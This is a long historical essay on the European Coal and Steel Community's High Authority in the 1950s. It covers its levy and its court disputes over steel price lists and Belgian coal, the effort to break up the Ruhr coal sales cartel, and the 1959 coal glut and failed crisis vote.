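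Scrap needed the most elaborate arrangements, because steelworks could not get enough of it within the Community and its price fluctuated sharply. The High Authority capped the price of Community scrap and set up an equalisation scheme, through which scrap users shared the extra cost of imports. If Community scrap cost $40 a tonne and imported scrap $60, and a tenth of the supply came from abroad, every steelworks would in effect pay about $42. Without the scheme, a steelworks that had to import its scrap would pay 50% more than a competitor with a local supplier.

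A temporary office of scrap consumers negotiated the imports. It reported to the High Authority and could not sign contracts itself, so the steel companies did much of the practical work but did not have the final say.

### The levy and the American loan

Monnet called the levy "the first European tax". The High Authority began collecting it in January 1953 at 0.3 per cent of the average value of production, and had raised it to 0.9 per cent by July, just below the level at which it would have needed the Council's consent. CVCE's *The ECSC levy (1 January 1953 to 31 January 1954)* (2013) gives the yield for the first thirteen months:

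| Country | Levy, million dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 20.3 | 47% |
| France, with the Saar | 12.7 | 30% |
| Belgium | 4.8 | 11% |
| Italy | 2.2 | 5% |
| Netherlands | 1.7 | 4% |
| Luxembourg | 1.3 | 3% |
| Total | 43.0 | 100% |

German firms paid almost half of the levy, and in June 1953 a German member of the Assembly passed on their complaints about the rate. At first, the High Authority used the money to run the Community and to repay the governments' start-up loans. It put the surplus into a guarantee fund to reassure lenders that it could repay what it borrowed.

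The fund helped secure a loan of $100 million from the United States government on 23 April 1954. The interest rate was 3.875 per cent, and the High Authority had 25 years to repay, starting after the third year. A year's interest was about $3.9 million, and the levy had brought in eleven times as much in its first thirteen months. European firms usually paid 7 or 8 per cent to borrow, if they could find a lender at all, so the High Authority could re-lend the money to them on much better terms.

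Monnet saw the loan as a turning point in American policy. He told an Assembly committee that the United States could give Europe money to rebuild, but could not tax its own citizens to develop an industry that would compete with theirs.

The American loan would have covered only about a thirtieth of what firms still planned to invest. A High Authority survey put their investment programmes at $5 billion, of which they had already spent $2 billion. The High Authority could therefore not steer investment across the whole Community, but it could help particular projects. It gave priority to mining coal and iron ore, to power stations at the pits and to coking plants. Workers' housing came next, because about 350,000 coal and steel workers, a fifth of the total, lived in poor conditions. Steelworks could borrow directly only if money was left over.

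Monnet expected modern plants to replace the least efficient ones and some workers to lose their jobs as a result. Besides its grants to these workers, the High Authority could lend to firms that wanted to move into other kinds of production.

In 1955 the High Authority decided to cut the levy to 0.7 per cent from July and to 0.45 per cent, half its peak, from January 1956. An Assembly committee had asked for reductions, but according to the European Parliament study, the High Authority agreed the cut with the Council, which it did not have to consult, and did not inform the Assembly. Members of the Assembly accused the High Authority of giving up its independence. Monnet defended the new rates in May 1955 but, in Piodi's account, avoided the question of why he had not consulted the Assembly. From 1957 the High Authority consulted the Assembly before each decision on the levy.

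### The dispute over steel prices

The High Authority did not cap steel prices, so producers could set their own, subject to Article 60's rules on publication and equal treatment. In April 1953 Monnet told an Assembly committee that he trusted competition to set prices, but warned that if prices in the different countries converged, he would regard that as an agreement among producers.

The High Authority's *Decision No 31-53* of 2 May 1953 put the publication rule into effect by requiring steel firms to publish their basic prices, extras, dealers' discounts, delivery points and terms of payment. A new list could take effect no earlier than five days after the High Authority received it. A companion decision, No 30-53, prohibited firms from charging more or less than their list prices. Buyers could then compare offers, and officials could check a mill's invoices against its list to see whether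 it treated customers alike.

The mills soon stopped following their own price lists. Maurice Lagrange, the Court's Advocate General, an independent lawyer who advised the judges on how to decide each case, explained why in *Opinion of Mr Lagrange* (Lagrange, 1954). He thought it clear that the mills in each country had agreed their list prices among themselves, as they had long done under government supervision. Some French list prices were higher than French mills had charged before the market opened. Demand was weak, and the mills gave buyers discounts without publishing lower prices, probably because they feared that publishing them would make prices fall faster.

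The High Authority could have fined the steel firms for breaking the rules or brought a case under the treaty's ban on cartels, but for eight months it did neither. Lagrange thought the suspected cartel probably included every steel firm in the Community, and that a case would have been "a sort of declaration of war on producers" just after the market had opened. A member of the High Authority had said publicly that keeping the original rules would have turned it into the cartel police.

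On 7 January 1954 the High Authority relaxed its rules on price lists and adopted three decisions. Under the most important, No 2/54, a steel mill had to publish a new list only if its actual prices over the previous 60 days differed from the old list by more than 2.5 per cent on average. Decision 1/54 allowed a mill to depart from its list if it did so uniformly in all comparable sales. Decision 3/54 required mills to report their average, largest and smallest deviations twice a month.

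A mill with a list price of $100 a tonne could now sell equal amounts at $98 and $97 without publishing a new list, because its average discount was within the 2.5 per cent limit. If it sold everything at $96, it had to publish a new list. It could also stay within the limit by selling half its steel at $100 and half at $95. Charging different prices for comparable sales was still illegal, but a customer who paid $100 could no longer tell from the published list that others were paying less. Only the High Authority would see the reported deviations.

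Most mills seem to have given the full 2.5 per cent at once, and the trade called it the "Monnet discount". As demand recovered later in 1954, discounts began to vary, and some firms issued new price lists without first agreeing them with their competitors. Lagrange concluded that, after the first few weeks, the new system was working as intended.

The French and Italian governments asked the Court to annul all three decisions, in Cases 1/54 and 2/54. Two associations of Italian steelmakers also sued. France argued that buyers and competitors could detect discrimination only if every price was public. If a mill could change its discount from day to day, it could always claim that two sales at different prices were not comparable. France also accused the High Authority of using the publication rules to push prices down, although the treaty gave it other powers for that purpose, such as setting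 maximum prices.

The case depended on the meaning of a few words in Article 60, which required firms to publish their price lists "to the extent and in the manner" that the High Authority prescribed. The High Authority argued that "to the extent" let it exempt small price changes from publication. The French pointed out that the next paragraph allowed a mill to match a competitor's price list, which it could hardly do without seeing the list. The High Authority replied that sellers learned of competitors' prices from their customers, and Lagrange accepted that they did.

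Lagrange found the wording inconclusive and turned to the treaty's purpose. He concluded that the treaty was meant to create a competitive market, and that rigid lists had frozen prices and made cartels easier to run. On 10 November he advised the Court to dismiss the French case, though he admitted the case was difficult.

The judges rejected his advice on 21 December 1954. CVCE's *First judgment of the Court of Justice of the ECSC, Case 1/54* describes the French ruling as the Court's first. The judges held that the duty to publish allowed no exception and that lists had to be published before any sale, according to the summary in *France v ECSC High Authority*. In the Italian case, decided the same day, the Court of Justice (1954) annulled the article of Decision 2/54 containing the tolerance and sent the matter back to the High Authority. It upheld the other two decisions, including the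 duty to report, and ordered the High Authority to pay its own costs and half of Italy's.

The Court was willing to examine the High Authority's conduct closely. When Italy complained late in the case that the High Authority had not properly consulted the Consultative Committee, the High Authority asked the judges to disregard the point. The judges considered it anyway, because failure to consult would have been enough to annul the decision. They obtained the committee's minutes and found that the High Authority had consulted it.

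Governments could sue on broader grounds than industry. Associations of firms could challenge general rules only as a misuse of powers, so in *Case 4/54 I.S.A. v High Authority* (1955), an Italian association alleged misuse under several provisions before the Court of Justice. France and Italy could argue that the High Authority had misread the treaty, and they won on that point.

The two governments accused the High Authority of enforcing the treaty too loosely; they were not trying to recover control of steel prices. The Court agreed with their complaint, and so was an effective check when the High Authority tried to rewrite a rule it found hard to enforce. But the judgment also restored the strict publication rule that the mills had disregarded in 1953, and only the High Authority could make them obey it. Lagrange thought the High Authority had probably been entitled to act against the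 suspected cartel but had no legal duty to do so.

### Belgian coal

Belgian mines could not have survived immediate competition. The Court later attributed their high costs to poor geology, years of low investment and higher wages than elsewhere. The treaty's transitional rules gave them until 1958 to adapt. Low-cost producers in other countries paid a special levy, which shrank over time, to fund the High Authority's equalisation payments to the Belgian mines. Italian mines also received temporary help.

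In return, the rules required the price of Belgian coal to fall immediately to roughly the production cost expected by the end of the transition, after the mines had modernised and the worst pits had closed. The payments made up part of the mines' lost income, and mines that failed to modernise could stop receiving them.

On 28 May 1955 the High Authority issued a new price list for Belgian coal and changed the payments, reducing or withdrawing them for some mines. The Belgian collieries' federation took the High Authority to court, arguing that the treaty left prices to firms except in a few specified cases and that the transitional rules did not allow the High Authority to set them. If a mine charged too much, the High Authority could reduce its payments.

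The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court, Fédération Charbonnière de Belgique/High Authority* (1956). It said that any penalty had to be proportionate, so the High Authority could reduce its payments to a mine only by the amount the mine had overcharged. A mine would then lose little by overcharging, and consumers would not get the cheaper coal they had been promised. The Court concluded that a rule requiring lower prices implied the power to set them, because the rule would not work without that power. But the High Authority could use this power only to deliver the price cut that the transitional rules required.

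The two sides also disagreed about production costs. Belgian coal sold for an average of 707 francs a tonne. The federation expected production to cost 744 francs, a loss of 37 francs a tonne, while the High Authority expected it to cost 704 francs, a profit of 3 francs. Much of the gap came from depreciation, the yearly allowance for wear on equipment, which the federation put at 65 francs and the High Authority at 38. The High Authority also deducted the subsidies it expected the Belgian government to pay the weakest mines. The Court held that even a mistake in choosing the basis for such a calculation did not in itself prove that the High Authority had misused its powers.

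In the steel case, the Court had stopped the High Authority from relaxing an explicit duty, but here it accepted a power that the treaty did not spell out. The Court also deferred to the High Authority's cost estimates, which was consistent with the treaty's limits on judicial review of economic conclusions.

### Monnet's resignation and the Mayer years

Monnet had always treated coal and steel as a first step. The next step was to be the European Defence Community, which would have combined the armed forces of the same six countries, including new German units, under common institutions. The six governments signed its treaty in 1952, but on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly refused to ratify it.

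Monnet then announced that he would not seek reappointment as president when his two-year term ended on 10 February 1955. He stayed on until his successor could take over, and used his last speeches to argue that the Community was too narrow. On 10 May he told the Assembly that coal and steel affected people's standard of living only indirectly, and that the six member states needed to pool more resources and adopt a common economic policy. The High Authority could not make these changes itself, because they required new treaties and therefore the support of national parliaments. After leaving, Monnet founded the Action Committee for the United States of Europe to campaign for further integration, and chaired it until 1975.

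René Mayer, a former French prime minister, succeeded Monnet in 1955. The High Authority had already been consulting the Council on matters where the treaty did not require it. According to the European Parliament study, it did so even more after the defence treaty failed, because it now understood how reluctant governments were to give up sovereignty. The study says the Council had become a second advisory body, and concludes that pressure from governments and the Assembly forced the High Authority to look for compromises. Its legal powers had not changed, but it was less willing to use them against a government's wishes.

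The Assembly responded by trying to question ministers directly. In 1954 one of its committees asked the Council to appear before it. The Council refused, though it did receive a delegation, and in 1956 all the ministers came. The Socialist members sometimes threatened to censure the High Authority but never had enough votes.

The High Authority was also slow to act against national coal organisations, including the Ruhr sales agencies. In France a central body, ATIC, controlled coal imports, so French steelworks could not freely order coal from German mines. Some of these bodies rested on national law, so the High Authority had to negotiate with governments as well as companies. In November 1954 Monnet told the Assembly that the High Authority was up against "systems which are accepted through force of habit", and that nobody in Europe had applied anti-cartel rules like the Community's before.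 The dispute over ATIC dragged on for years, partly for legal reasons, before the High Authority ordered the French government to dismantle it on 1 January 1958.

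## The attempt to break up the Ruhr coal sales cartel, 1945–1969

The High Authority was slow to challenge the Ruhr coal sales agencies, which descended from the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate. The region's main coal producers founded the syndicate in Essen in February 1893, and by 1913 it accounted for 93 per cent of the Ruhr's coal output and 54 per cent of Germany's. Emil Kirdorf, one of its leaders, called for annexations in 1914.

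In a syndicate of this kind, the mines keep their separate owners but sell through a joint agency, which issues one price list, takes the orders and divides them among the mines according to agreed quotas. Suppose three mines have quotas of five, three and two million tonnes, and orders fall to eight million. The agency gives each mine 80 per cent of its quota, so they produce 4, 2.4 and 1.6 million tonnes. If the mines competed instead, the two larger ones could supply the whole market, and the smallest might have to cut its prices or close.

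German governments found the syndicate useful. When it nearly collapsed in 1915, the government pressed its members to renew it. After the revolution of 1918 it became a semi-public corporation, and in 1941 the Nazi state made it a compulsory cartel.

### Allied decartelisation

The occupying powers dissolved the syndicate in 1945, and the British arrested some forty leading Ruhr industrialists that September. But the occupiers also needed coal urgently. *Zur Entwicklung des Ruhrkohlenbergbaus* (Kroker 1992), a history of Ruhr mining, describes how the authorities threatened to evict miners or take away their extra food rations if they did not work their shifts regularly. Even so, the mines produced only 50.5 million tonnes in 1946. A central office made it easier to distribute scarce coal, and from 1947 a new body, Deutscher Kohlenverkauf (German Coal Sales), did much of the syndicate's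 work.

The British and Americans issued Law 75 in November 1948 to liquidate the large industrial combines. The Allied High Commission later issued its own law, reproduced by CVCE, which listed the companies to be liquidated. The commissioners could treat any other company the same way if they found it to be an excessive concentration of economic power. They appointed the liquidators and consulted German authorities only if they thought it useful.

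German steelmakers had expected some kind of break-up. In 1945 Vereinigte Stahlwerke, the largest steel combine, drew up its own plan, which would have left 12 to 15 larger steel companies in the British zone.

Allied control of these companies gave the United States leverage over Adenauer while his delegates were negotiating in Paris. The Americans wanted strong anti-cartel articles in the treaty and wanted the old trusts broken up before the common market opened. Under the settlement, four independent sales agencies were to replace Deutscher Kohlenverkauf. Vereinigte Stahlwerke would be split into thirteen companies and Krupp into two, and the steel companies were supposed to give up their coal mines.

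The mine owners fought these plans. Czierpka (2019) summarizes her research on the dispute in *The Ruhr's mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority*. She argues that the German government sacrificed the industry's interests to get into the Community, and that West Germany would have left very early on if the Allies had not forced it to stay.

### The rules in Articles 65 and 66

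The anti-cartel articles were weaker than American officials had wanted, but ten years later one of those officials still considered them a radical change for European heavy industry. Article 65 prohibited agreements and concerted practices among firms that tended to restrict competition, such as fixing prices, limiting output or dividing up customers. Such agreements were void. Only the High Authority could decide whether an agreement complied with the treaty, subject to appeal to the Court, and it could fine a firm up to twice its sales of the products concerned.

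But Article 65 also required the High Authority to authorise joint selling that met three requirements. The joint selling had to substantially improve production or distribution. The agreement had to be essential to that improvement and no more restrictive than necessary. It also could not give the firms the power to determine prices, or to control or limit output or sales, for a substantial part of the product in the common market, or shield them from effective competition by other firms. A very large cartel could fail the last requirement even if it distributed coal efficiently. The High Authority could attach conditions to its permission, limit it in time, and withdraw it if the agreement's effects no longer met the requirements.

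Article 66 required the High Authority to approve mergers in advance, except those below a size limit, because firms that were forbidden to agree on prices might merge and set them as a single company. The High Authority had to allow a merger if the new group would not gain an artificial advantage in access to supplies, or the power to influence prices, restrict output or sales, or impair effective competition in a substantial part of the market. In deciding this, it had to consider the size of similar firms elsewhere in the Community, so a German steelmaker could argue that it needed to match a large French competitor.

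The High Authority could order firms that had merged unlawfully to separate. If they refused, it could impose daily penalties of up to 0.1 per cent of the value of the assets and, if they still refused, arrange a forced sale. It could fine firms 10 per cent of the assets' value for merging without asking, and it could fine a coal or steel firm 15 per cent for taking part in an unlawful merger.

### GEORG and the negotiations of 1953–1955

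When the common market opened in 1953, the Ruhr mines were selling their coal through Gemeinschaftsorganisation Ruhrkohle (GEORG). It had six agencies instead of the four planned in 1951, and none of them was independent. Franz Etzel, the High Authority's vice-president, told the Assembly in May 1955 that GEORG brought together 55 mining companies with about half of the Community's coal output (Etzel 1955, *Déclaration de Franz Etzel*). It sold 80 million of the Ruhr's 98 million tonnes of marketable coal, including 8 million outside the Community.

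Etzel said that the High Authority had found this system incompatible with the treaty. It could have set a deadline and declared GEORG illegal once it passed, but it chose to negotiate because a simple ban would have left the mines, their customers and their workers unsure which of GEORG's tasks could lawfully continue. The old rules stayed in force while the High Authority considered GEORG's application for authorisation. They expired only on 22 February 1956, according to a legal opinion in the database lagen.nu, so GEORG operated for three years after the common market in coal opened.

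The hardest problem was what the mining companies called balancing employment. Mines produced different mixtures of grades, and demand for each grade rose and fell separately. If the agencies simply competed, one might be busy while another ran short of orders and its miners lost shifts. Etzel said the treaty required both competition and a fair distribution of work, and that these aims conflicted.

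The plan of May 1955 divided the market between six independent agencies and a joint office. The agencies would sell about 47 million of the 72 million tonnes that went to Community buyers, and the office would sell the other 25 million. The office would serve the German federal railways, which had asked to buy from a central seller, and customers that bought at least 50,000 tonnes a year and chose to use it. It could direct these orders to agencies whose mines lacked work.

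By November the six agencies had become three. In a second speech, also published as *Déclaration de Franz Etzel* (1955), Etzel admitted that this might look like a concession to centralisation, but argued that larger agencies could balance orders among their own mines and would need less help from the joint office. All but one small mine had accepted the plan, although the companies still thought a single organisation would be best.

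The High Authority authorised the new system in three decisions on 15 February 1956. The agencies, called Geitling, Präsident and Mausegatt, were supposed to compete. Etzel had described the main changes to the Assembly:

| | Under GEORG | Under the 1956 system |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Six agencies under central control | Three independent agencies, with a joint office under them |
| Prices and sales terms | Set centrally | Set by each agency |
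| Administrative costs and dealers' discounts | Pooled among all the agencies | Charged to each agency's own accounts |
| Staff and sales representatives | Hired centrally or shared | Chosen by each agency |
| Balancing orders among mines | Decided by the central office | Done within each agency first, and between agencies subject to a High Authority veto |

The joint office could also help share out coal when demand exceeded supply but the High Authority had not yet declared a serious shortage. The agencies could adopt common rules for this by unanimous vote, and the High Authority could veto them. The agencies were supposed to compete, but the joint office allowed them to forecast sales and divide orders together. They also pooled the cost of moving coal to the Rhine port of Ruhrort, loaded seagoing ships jointly and could export jointly to countries outside the Community.

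### Three agencies acting as one

The agencies soon showed that they hardly saw each other as competitors. Wholesalers had to buy a minimum amount before they could deal directly with an agency, and Geitling wanted to count purchases from all three Ruhr agencies towards that minimum. A dealer who bought 4,000 tonnes from Geitling and 2,000 from Präsident would have all 6,000 tonnes counted, but only 4,000 if the other 2,000 came from a Belgian mine. In March 1957 the Court found, according to the summary in *Geitling Ruhrkohlen-Verkaufsgesellschaft and Others v ECSC High Authority* (1957), that such a rule could discriminate between producers, because Geitling was supposed to compete with the other two agencies as it did with mines elsewhere.

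In February 1960 the three agencies also jointly asked the European Court of Justice to suspend the High Authority's refusal to authorise their trading rules (*Comptoirs de Vente du Charbon de la Ruhr*, 1960). In another case that year, the Court held that an agency could not justify restricting trade merely because it was convenient to deal with as few wholesalers as possible. The agencies existed to spare the mines the work of selling, so supplying wholesalers was their job.

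On 17 May 1960, thirty-eight Ruhr mining companies and the three agencies founded a single sales company. Three days later, they asked the High Authority to authorise it. Their agreement gave the company the exclusive right to sell the members' coal, apart from some reserved deliveries, from 1 July 1960 to 31 March 1963. The mines were openly asking to bring back a central seller four years after the High Authority had replaced GEORG.

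### The refusal and the Court's judgment

The High Authority refused to authorise the joint selling company on 22 June 1960. According to Advocate General Karl Roemer's summary in *Opinion of Mr Roemer* (1962), it accepted that joint selling by a number of mines could substantially improve distribution. Its main objection was that the company would determine prices and control sales for a substantial part of the coal in the common market.

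The mines replied that they could not control prices when they had to compete with imported coal and fuel oil. The High Authority answered that Ruhr prices influenced those of neighbouring coalfields, and that the mines had rarely cut their prices to match other suppliers. Oil was also a poor substitute for some coal products, especially the coking coal that steelworks needed. The German government also protected Ruhr coal with a duty on imported coal and a tax on fuel oil.

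The mines argued that Article 65 prohibited only something close to a monopoly, meaning a cartel that could raise prices appreciably without losing many customers. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia joined the case on their side and argued that unforeseen changes in competition justified reading the article more broadly.

Supporters of the mines' position also tried to change the treaty. The High Authority and the Council could jointly propose limited amendments, and the Court then had to decide whether they were permissible. A proposed amendment would have allowed a cartel covering a whole coalfield if it helped make coal competitive again and prevent economic and social disturbance. The Court rejected the proposal in 1961, partly because its wording was too vague to replace Article 65's precise conditions. The High Authority had refused to approve the Ruhr company under the existing rule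 while supporting an amendment that might have allowed it to do so.

Roemer defended the High Authority's finding on prices, noting that the mines had admitted in their own application that joint selling could have a limited influence on prices. But he argued that the High Authority had not properly shown that the company would control sales, and that it had wrongly counted coal that the mining groups delivered to their own plants or to associated firms. Deliveries to their own plants alone, which never reached the open market, came to about 7.2 million tonnes of coal and coke in 1960/61.

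The European Court of Justice upheld the refusal on 18 May 1962 in *Case 13/60 Geitling v High Authority*. Its reasoning rested on the difference between fixing a price and determining one, according to a summary in *Geitling Ruhrkohlen-Verkaufsgesellschaft and Others v ECSC High Authority*. Any agency that issues a common price list fixes prices, but it determines them only if it can keep them at an appreciably different level from the one competition would produce. If competing mines would have charged 60 marks a tonne, for example, an agency that also charged 60 marks would be fixing the price but not determining it, while an agency that could hold the price at 66 marks would be determining it.

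This test was hard to apply because nobody could observe what the price would have been without the cartel. But the Court required only that a cartel might change prices, so the High Authority could refuse one before it started operating.

The Court accepted that large production and sales units were normal in coal and steel, and that they would have some power over prices. The treaty required only that enough competition remain for the common market to work. The ruling helped the High Authority defend its refusal to approve the single company, but it also confirmed that the Ruhr's mines could go on selling jointly in large groups.

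### French coal imports and steel mergers

Critics could ask whether the High Authority was treating the Ruhr more harshly than France, where the state-backed agency ATIC signed every contract for imported coal. ATIC could veto an order that it thought broke the treaty or French rules. Only five large buying groups and certain approved buyers and wholesalers could import through it, and a wholesaler had to buy a set amount of French coal to qualify. French buyers could not order from dealers in other Community countries.

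By November 1955 France had agreed to end compulsory joint buying for its steelworks, drop the requirement to buy French coal and open importing to more wholesalers. It refused to give up ATIC's exclusive right to sign contracts or the ban on foreign dealers, and it claimed the right to decide who counted as a wholesaler. Etzel told the Assembly that the High Authority had therefore begun the formal procedure against France under Article 88. The High Authority sent France its letter on 21 November, the same day it told the Ruhr mines that it accepted their plan in principle.

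The High Authority applied some of the same principles to France and Germany. It held that a French wholesaler should not have to buy French coal to qualify as an importer, and that a German wholesaler should not have to buy from all three Ruhr agencies together. It also made Cobechar, the joint seller of nearly 13 million tonnes of Belgian coal, give up its power to regulate the output of individual mines. But the High Authority had weaker powers over governments than over firms, and its order to dismantle ATIC came almost two years after GEORG had ended.

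In steel, the Allied break-up did not last either. In the 1960s the High Authority allowed August Thyssen-Hütte to take over Phoenix-Rheinrohr, though both had come out of the old Vereinigte Stahlwerke combine. Mergers like this were easier to justify under Article 66 than a single Ruhr coal seller was under Article 65. A merged German steelmaker still faced large competitors in Germany and the other five countries, and the High Authority had to take their size into account. A single coal seller would have ended competition among almost all the mines in the Community's largest coalfield.

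### Why competition did not take hold

Czierpka disagrees with the usual view that the High Authority was too weak to enforce the treaty against national interests. She argues that it broke up the traditional Ruhr sales structure despite fierce resistance from an industry backed by the German government. The legal changes support her argument, since GEORG lost its authority and the mines did not get the single company they wanted. There is less evidence that the High Authority changed how the mines behaved, because the three agencies kept a joint office, challenged the High Authority together and then tried to merge their sales.

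At the other extreme, Gillingham sees the Community as the culmination of a quarter-century of efforts by Ruhr industry to draw its western neighbours into cartels. The coal dispute does not fit this view well, because the High Authority spent years forcing the Ruhr mines to give up an organisation they wanted to keep.

Strong political support for joint selling made it difficult to end outright. The High Authority kept in touch with the federal government and the miners' unions throughout the negotiations of 1955, and it wanted workers on the committee that would discuss the new system. Even the railways, a major customer, asked to keep a central seller. The High Authority had the legal power to ban GEORG, but it had no organisation of its own that could immediately take over the sale of tens of millions of tonnes of coal. In a shortage it would also have needed the mines' sales offices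 to carry out its allocations.

The High Authority was willing to enforce Article 65 in 1960, when it refused to authorize a single sales company and successfully defended that decision in Court. Its mistake came in 1956, when it replaced one cartel with three large ones made up of the same companies and gave them a joint office. Each agency could undercut the others, but all three would then have earned less, and the existing arrangements made cooperation easy. When demand for coal fell from 1958, the mines became even less willing to compete for the remaining orders.

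Joint selling protected some miners. An agency that spread a loss of orders across mines could keep a mine open through a temporary slump, and the treaty required the High Authority to safeguard continuity of employment. Sudden closures could also have destroyed capacity that the Community would need in the next shortage. But spreading orders did not create more demand, so some miners kept their shifts at the expense of others. Buyers paid to support the higher-cost mines, and steelworks outside the Ruhr had no say in which ones.

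The High Authority's plan suggests that the mines did not need a single seller to balance employment. In 1955 the High Authority expected that selling about a third of the coal for Community buyers jointly would be enough, and it could change that share later. It could also give grants to redundant workers and, in a crisis, set production quotas. These measures had costs and limits, but they did not require all the Ruhr mines to charge the same price. The employment argument was therefore a reasonable defence of some joint selling, but a weak one for the single company of 1960.

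### Ruhrkohle AG

Separate agencies went on selling Ruhr coal until the late 1960s, when the mine owners found another way to create a single seller. Most of the region's mining companies agreed to transfer their mines to a new company, Ruhrkohle AG. Article 65 covered agreements between firms, so it no longer applied to pricing among mines owned by the same firm.

The transfer still needed permission under Article 66. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work in 1967, granted it on 27 November 1969. The Commission recognised that Ruhrkohle would have a strong position over wholesalers and consumers, so it required the company to submit any change in its terms of business for approval, to prevent it from unduly restricting competition among dealers.

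The Commission enforced the condition, and in June 1972 Ruhrkohle had to submit new sales terms to it. But a rule about dealers could not restore competition among the mines. In 1960 the High Authority had refused a joint sales company partly because it would hold too much of the market, but in 1969, with coal in decline, the Commission accepted a company that owned the mines as well.

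## The coal glut of 1958–1959 and the end of the High Authority

The decline in coal that led the Commission to accept Ruhrkohle began in 1958. Europe had been short of coal for most of the post-war years, and the treaty's negotiators had worried mainly about how to share it out. By the end of 1958 millions of tonnes lay unsold at the pitheads. The High Authority had never used its power to impose production quotas, and it now decided to ask for them.

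### Why coal stopped selling

Much of the surplus came from decisions governments and firms made during a shortage. In *Coal and common market*, a study of the European Assembly's debates on coal, Shaev (2021) describes how the Suez crisis of 1956 led the six countries to build up large stocks, with the High Authority's encouragement. They also signed long-term contracts for American coal when shipping was expensive. René Mayer, then the High Authority's president, told an Assembly committee that freight rates would stay high, so American coal would not be a major problem for European mines. His vice-president, Franz Etzel, said that demand would exceed production for a long time, and the High Authority called for new pits.

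Heinrich Deist, a German Social Democrat in the Assembly, predicted that freight rates would fall after the crisis, and they did. Coal imports from outside the Community rose from 13.9 million tonnes in 1954 to 31.6 million in 1958, and West Germany's more than tripled.

Households and factories were also switching to oil and gas, which were easier to use. In a report to his party group in spring 1957, Deist forecast that coal's share of the Community's energy would fall from 69 per cent in 1955 to 49 per cent twenty years later. Shaev shows that even this forecast was too optimistic, as the share had fallen to 36.3 per cent by 1965 and 22.4 per cent by 1970.

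The recession of 1958, which TIME blamed for the glut, was mild, and by the following spring most of Western Europe's economies were flourishing again. The recession helps explain why stocks rose so suddenly, but cheap oil and American coal kept demand from recovering. Albert Coppé, a Belgian member of the High Authority, told the Assembly committee in March 1959 that a cyclical crisis had coincided with Europe's worst structural coal crisis in a hundred years.

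### Stocks, short-time working and closures

By early 1959 the Community's surplus had reached 26 million tons, 7 million of them in Belgium. A few weeks later TIME put the Ruhr's surplus at more than 14 million tons, which suggests that the other coalfields held about 5 million. Belgium was in by far the worst position for its size, with a surplus equal to more than three months of its expected output for 1959, compared with about six weeks for the Ruhr.

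The Ruhr mines had laid off 20,000 miners. In Belgium, some miners were working three or four days a week. The Belgian National Coal Board decided to close eight of the thirteen mines in the Borinage, an old coalfield with deep, narrow seams, and to limit the other five to 8,000 tons a day. Successive governments had put off these closures for years. *Belgian Coal Crisis*, an N.Z. Press Association dispatch from Brussels, reported that 33,000 of the country's 137,000 miners were on strike in February 1959. Nearly half of Belgium's miners were Italian, so the closures also threatened many workers from Italy, whose government would vote against the quotas.

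France and the Netherlands were under less pressure to cut production. Their mines expected to produce about as much in 1959 as the High Authority thought they could sell.

### The High Authority's plan

In autumn 1958 the High Authority encouraged governments to voluntarily subsidise stocks, use more Community coal and limit imports. It recommended that West Germany admit 5 million tonnes of foreign coal duty-free and charge 20 marks (about $4.76) on each further tonne. By February 1959 its president, Paul Finet, conceded that these measures were not enough and said he would propose declaring a manifest crisis. Gerard Nederhorst, a Dutch socialist in the Assembly, complained that the High Authority had left the coal problem entirely to governments.

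The High Authority sent the Council its first detailed programme on 18 April (Haute Autorité, 1959). It used the milder form of quota that Article 58 allowed, a levy on output above a reference level. Each mining company's reference was the average of what it had produced and what it had sold in 1958. A company that had mined 1.1 million tonnes and sold 0.9 million would have a reference of 1 million. If it then produced and sold 1.03 million tonnes, it would pay $1 a tonne on the first 10,000 above the reference, $2 on the next 10,000 and $3 on the last, or $60,000 in all. The rate would rise to a maximum of $5. Companies would also pay $5 on each tonne they added to their stocks beyond a small allowance.

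The High Authority also wanted each government to hold imports from outside the Community to 25 per cent above their 1954 level. It chose 1954 because that was the only recent year when imports had matched the Community's needs.

| Coal imports from outside the Community, million tonnes | 1954 | 1958 | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 3.9 | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| France | 2.2 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
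| Italy | 4.8 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Netherlands | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Total | 13.9 | 31.6 | 17.4 |

The import limits would have done much more than the production ceilings to reduce the surplus. They would have taken about 14 million tonnes a year off the market, roughly as much as the Ruhr's unsold stock.

The High Authority softened the plan before a private meeting with the economics ministers. In its memorandum of 2 May (Haute Autorité, 1959), it let companies produce up to 105 per cent of their reference before paying a fine, and cut the plan's duration from twelve months to six. It also proposed to start revising Article 58 so that it could limit stocks without production quotas, or apply crisis measures to only part of the common market. In effect, it admitted that the article did not fit a crisis that had hit one country much harder than the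 others.

The German representative took up this point at the meeting on 4 May. His paper, *Considérations formulées par le représentant allemand* (Haute Autorité, 1959), argued that it made little sense to apply an article while rewriting it because of its defects. Production ceilings would hinder companies that were trying to modernise. German output had already fallen by 1.8 million tonnes in the first three months of the year, so only Belgium needed special measures. He suggested that mining companies promise to stay within the High Authority's figures, and that governments agree how far to cut imports but each choose how to do it.

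Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French industry minister, was chairing the Council and looked for a compromise. *Suggestions faites par Jean-Marcel Jeanneney* (Jeanneney, 1959), his personal proposal to the other ministers, dropped quotas for individual companies. The High Authority would impose a fine only if a country's output, or the Saar's, exceeded its forecast by more than 2 per cent in the second half of the year, and would divide the fine among the mines there.

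The Assembly backed the High Authority's more interventionist approach that month. On 11 May the High Authority sent the Council the final version of its plan, *Propositions de mise en oeuvre des articles 58, 74 et 95* (Haute Autorité, 1959). This restored a separate ceiling for each company, which Jeanneney had tried to avoid, and a $5 fine for each tonne above it. The ceiling applied to sales, so a mine could keep producing if it stored the surplus. Companies could also offset one mine's excess against another's shortfall. The ceilings totalled 242.4 million tonnes, the Community's production forecast for the year. The plan would run from 1 June to 30 November.

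### The vote of 14 May 1959

The ministers met in Strasbourg on 14 May and argued for nearly seven hours. Laybourn (1959) reports in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, an article for Le Monde, that those three governments voted against declaring a manifest crisis. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour. The Luxembourg minister at first agreed only conditionally, and Jeanneney had to press him several times for a firm answer.

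With France and West Germany both against it, the plan could not pass on a second reading either. It would have passed by four votes to two if one of them had changed sides, but Italy's vote alone would not have been enough.

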